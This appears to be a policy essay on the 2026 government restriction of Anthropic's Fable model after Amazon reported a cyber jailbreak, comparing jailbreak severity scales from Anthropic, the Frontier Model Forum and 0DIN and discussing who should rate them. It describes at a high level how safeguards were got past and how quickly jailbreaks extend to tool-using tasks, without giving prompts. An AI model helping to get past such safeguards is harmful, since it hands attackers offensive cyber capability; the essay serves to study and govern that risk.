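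The Commerce Department had used its power to tell a company that it needs a licence to export a product. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

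Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

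While Fable was offline, Anthropic trained a new filter to block what Amazon had reported. The company says the filter stops that technique in over 99% of cases, though this figure doesn't show how well the filter handles variations. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore made Fable somewhat less useful to programmers to close a gap it didn't think was dangerous.

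### Two readings of the same finding

Anthropic based its case on what other models could do. It found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration when asked, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Taking Fable away from attackers achieved little if they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist, who told Axios that the model had done work that defenders need. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

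David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected this argument. According to Tom's Hardware, he said it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, an answer from Fable is more worrying than the same answer from GPT-5.5, because whoever got past Fable's safeguards might then reach abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that Anthropic itself had judged the version without these safeguards too risky for public release. If the safeguards were easy to break, Fable could pose much the same risk.

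Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it is still good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained. It can't show whether someone could have extended their method to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic said that testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. That was a different jailbreak, but it suggests that skilled people can quickly extend a narrow result.

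On the public evidence, Amazon's finding was minor, but it was reasonable to worry about where it might lead. A few days of testing would have addressed that worry more directly than a worldwide shutdown. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from inside China. If that suspicion drove the decision, agreement about how serious the jailbreak was would not have kept Fable online.

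### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

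- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
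- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

Capability gain depends on knowledge of hacking, and ease of weaponisation depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help only after weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. If the model produces ten supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, the capability gain is smaller because the attacker needs the expertise to tell which one.

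The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the assessment ends at CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

A rater may raise the resulting level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is a single very dangerous result, such as the discovery of a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique behind it was narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that nobody can fix the weakness soon, or that an attacker could combine it with other unfixed weaknesses.

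Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious, because it would have given an attacker something new and valuable. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

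Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons are right, because other public models could do the same work. That result is sensible, but Anthropic proposed the scale just after losing its product for nearly three weeks.

The baseline is the most contestable part of the rating. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague replicated the few Anthropic cybersecurity capabilities that could be verified, using a much smaller and cheaper model inside more sophisticated software. Another group found that several cheaper models working together matched Fable's performance. If such combinations count as existing tools, many jailbreaks of Fable would provide little or no capability gain. They would score higher if the rater compared Fable only with weaker models as sold. Anthropic's terms, "widely available" models and "publicly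 deployed" resources, don't specify how much engineering the rater should assume an attacker can do.

A careless developer could also lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. A jailbreak that gets a well-defended model to write a certain attack adds no risk if a rival's model will write it when asked. The low score is a fair measure of the added risk, but every developer could then cite the others as a reason not to fix its own model. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar excuse for publishing.

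### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework is meant to help developers identify which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum intends it as a standard across companies. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime.

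The framework has four parts, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood.

| What the rater asks | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak add to existing tools? | Capability gain: 0 ends the assessment, 4 is expert-level help | Capability gain: 0 is no improvement, 3 is close to the model without safeguards |
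| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth: 0 for a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation: higher if the model does more of the work | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can automate an attack |
| How easily can an attacker get it? | Discoverability: 0 if confidential or very hard to find, full marks if public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up |
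| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Tom's Hardware calls the two schemes strikingly similar but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. Both schemes use a moving baseline. In the Forum's framework, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score 0 for capability gain, because criminals can already buy such attacks. The jailbreak scores higher if the model can produce a better attack than they could buy.

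The Forum gives capability gain more influence over the final rating by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. In a plain sum, a jailbreak that adds very little capability could still receive a high total by being broad, easy to use and public. The ceiling prevents this. A 0 means that the developer should deal with the jailbreak under its usage policies and ordinary security ratings, and the Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful.

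On the Forum's capability scale, raters seem to compare the jailbroken model with other tools to give a 0, but with the same model without safeguards to give a 3. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model could therefore fit both scores. Presumably it should score 0, since an attacker gains nothing new, but raters will need clear wording to reach the same answer.

Some existing scales don't use capability gain at all. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

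JEF = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F is how much of the forbidden content the replies contain. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has an average F of 80%. It scores 6.95.

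If that jailbreak affected all five companies and nothing else changed, its JEF score would rise by one point to 7.95. Under Anthropic's draft, evidence that many companies' models give the same help could reduce the rating to zero. Both results can be right, because JEF measures how widespread a weakness is, which is useful for deciding how many developers to warn, while capability gain measures what an attacker gets from one model.

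### How publication changes the rating

Anthropic's draft gives a public technique the maximum score for discoverability and gives 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even if the model and the technique stay the same.

Under the Forum's framework, a hypothetical jailbreak might score 2 each for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. If finding it took great expense, it scores 0 for ease of discovery, for a total of 6 out of 12. Once someone posts the technique online, its score for ease of discovery rises to 3 and its total to 9.

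The increase makes sense because more people can now use the jailbreak. But Anthropic proposes to use the ratings to decide how strongly it responds, which gives researchers an incentive to publish. Publishing a jailbreak could raise its rating and get it fixed sooner, but the company might then cite the higher rating as proof that the researcher acted irresponsibly.

A rater could avoid much of this by giving each confidential jailbreak two ratings, one for how serious it is now and one for how serious it would be if it leaked. The developer could use the second to decide how quickly to prepare a fix. In the invented example, the developer would plan for a total of 9 from the start.

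Anthropic's rule may also make secrecy look safer than it is. A criminal could still find a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, particularly if it is simple. The draft gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, so a simple, unpublished jailbreak could qualify for both scores. The Forum's scoring, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends on how hard the technique is to find or look up, which is a better guide to whether attackers already have it.

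Publishing a jailbreak that gives no capability gain doesn't change its rating. Amazon's technique would stay at CJS-0 if everyone knew it, assuming Anthropic assessed it correctly. Publishing what a jailbreak produces can lower its rating. If a jailbroken model finds a new software flaw and the details become public, scanners will soon detect the flaw, and finding it again will add little. But people who haven't updated their software may be in more danger for a while, so a lower rating doesn't mean that publication made them safer.

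### Who should do the scoring?

A developer can usually score a jailbreak fastest, because it has the model, the filters and the records of what users asked. But it also has a strong reason to give a low score, since a high one could alarm customers, force an expensive repair or, after June 2026, lead the government to restrict the model. Anthropic publicly explained why it counted none of Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, but a private CJS score would be harder to challenge.

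Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. But unless someone else applies the severity scale, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. For the most severe ones, it promises to begin adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, which is a very high threshold for the fastest response.

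People who report jailbreaks have interests too. Outside researchers may want a high rating because it brings credit or a larger bounty, and a rival company may gain if a competitor's model goes offline. Amazon's position was more complicated because it is a major investor in Anthropic.

A government grader would have no product to protect, but officials may tend to give high ratings because the public will blame them more for an attack they failed to prevent than for the loss of a useful model. The Trump administration was also in a long-running dispute with Anthropic over how its models could be used. A person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would avoid crossing the White House.

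CNAS proposed a more orderly version of government grading on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. For Amazon's finding, this would have provided an independent version of Anthropic's comparison and tested whether the method led anywhere worse. The agencies would then judge four things:

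- *universality*, or how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on;
- *depth*, or whether it works in one exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task with tools;
- *unlocks*, or how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it;
- *diffusion*, or how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Depth is a useful addition because a model that keeps helping through a long attack is more dangerous than one that answers a single question. The government would base its response on the rating. It could ask for a fix, restrict the model to users who had verified their identity or, at the extreme, end public access.

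The weaker part of the plan is that the same process would authorise public disclosure. Officials could delay findings for political reasons, as they reportedly did with NIST's unpublished red-teaming study. CAISI also has limited money to reproduce every reported jailbreak. It would be better for government testers to reproduce the attack and publish a rating, and for researchers to keep the right to publish a high-level account after an agreed period. It would also help if a different office decided on restrictions, so that testers weren't under pressure to justify a decision their superiors had already made.

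Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to handle appeals, which would be useful whoever gives the first rating. For an appeal to work, the rater would have to record the baseline as well as the scores: which models and tools they compared, when, and how much skill they assumed an attacker had. Anthropic did some of this by naming the models it tried against Amazon's finding.

Before anyone relies on either scale, developers, government testers and outside specialists could each score the same 20 jailbreaks without seeing the others' answers. They may well disagree, since Anthropic's crowd workers and reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, and judging capability gain takes more expertise than judging whether an attack worked. If developers consistently gave lower scores than the other groups, the trial would also show how much their interests affected their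 scoring.

### What a scale for cyberattacks leaves out

Both new frameworks cover only cyberattacks, and some of their rules would work badly for biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic regards narrow jailbreaks as less serious partly because an attacker usually needs to complete several different steps. But a narrow jailbreak could still be catastrophic if it supplied the one step that a group making a weapon could not work out. Anthropic's draft lets raters use their discretion to raise the level for a single dangerous output, but a scale for biology would need to do this by default.

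Baselines are also harder to establish in biology. A tester can check whether another model finds a software flaw by running that model on the same code. Checking whether two models give equally useful help with a pathogen could take laboratory work that nobody should do just to rate a jailbreak. Raters would have to rely on experts' judgement and would have less evidence to publish in support of a score.

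Even within cybersecurity, Anthropic's rules put most weight on what helps experts, but many novices using familiar attacks can also do a lot of damage. A jailbreak that let thousands of unskilled people run an ordinary ransomware attack might score low on capability gain because criminals already have the tools, even though the number of victims could rise sharply. The draft partly accounts for this by having raters consider ease of weaponisation, but a capability score of 0 ends the assessment before they get to it.

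The cyber filters that accompany Anthropic's scale also do not cover fraud or scams unless they involve malicious software or other hacking. Capability gain is the wrong measure for some outputs. A chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves does damage even if another chatbot would have said the same, and a racist image can hurt people even though anyone could have drawn it.

0DIN's scale covers more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. But F measures how much forbidden content a model produced, so it doesn't distinguish a complete recipe that is in every library from one that is not.
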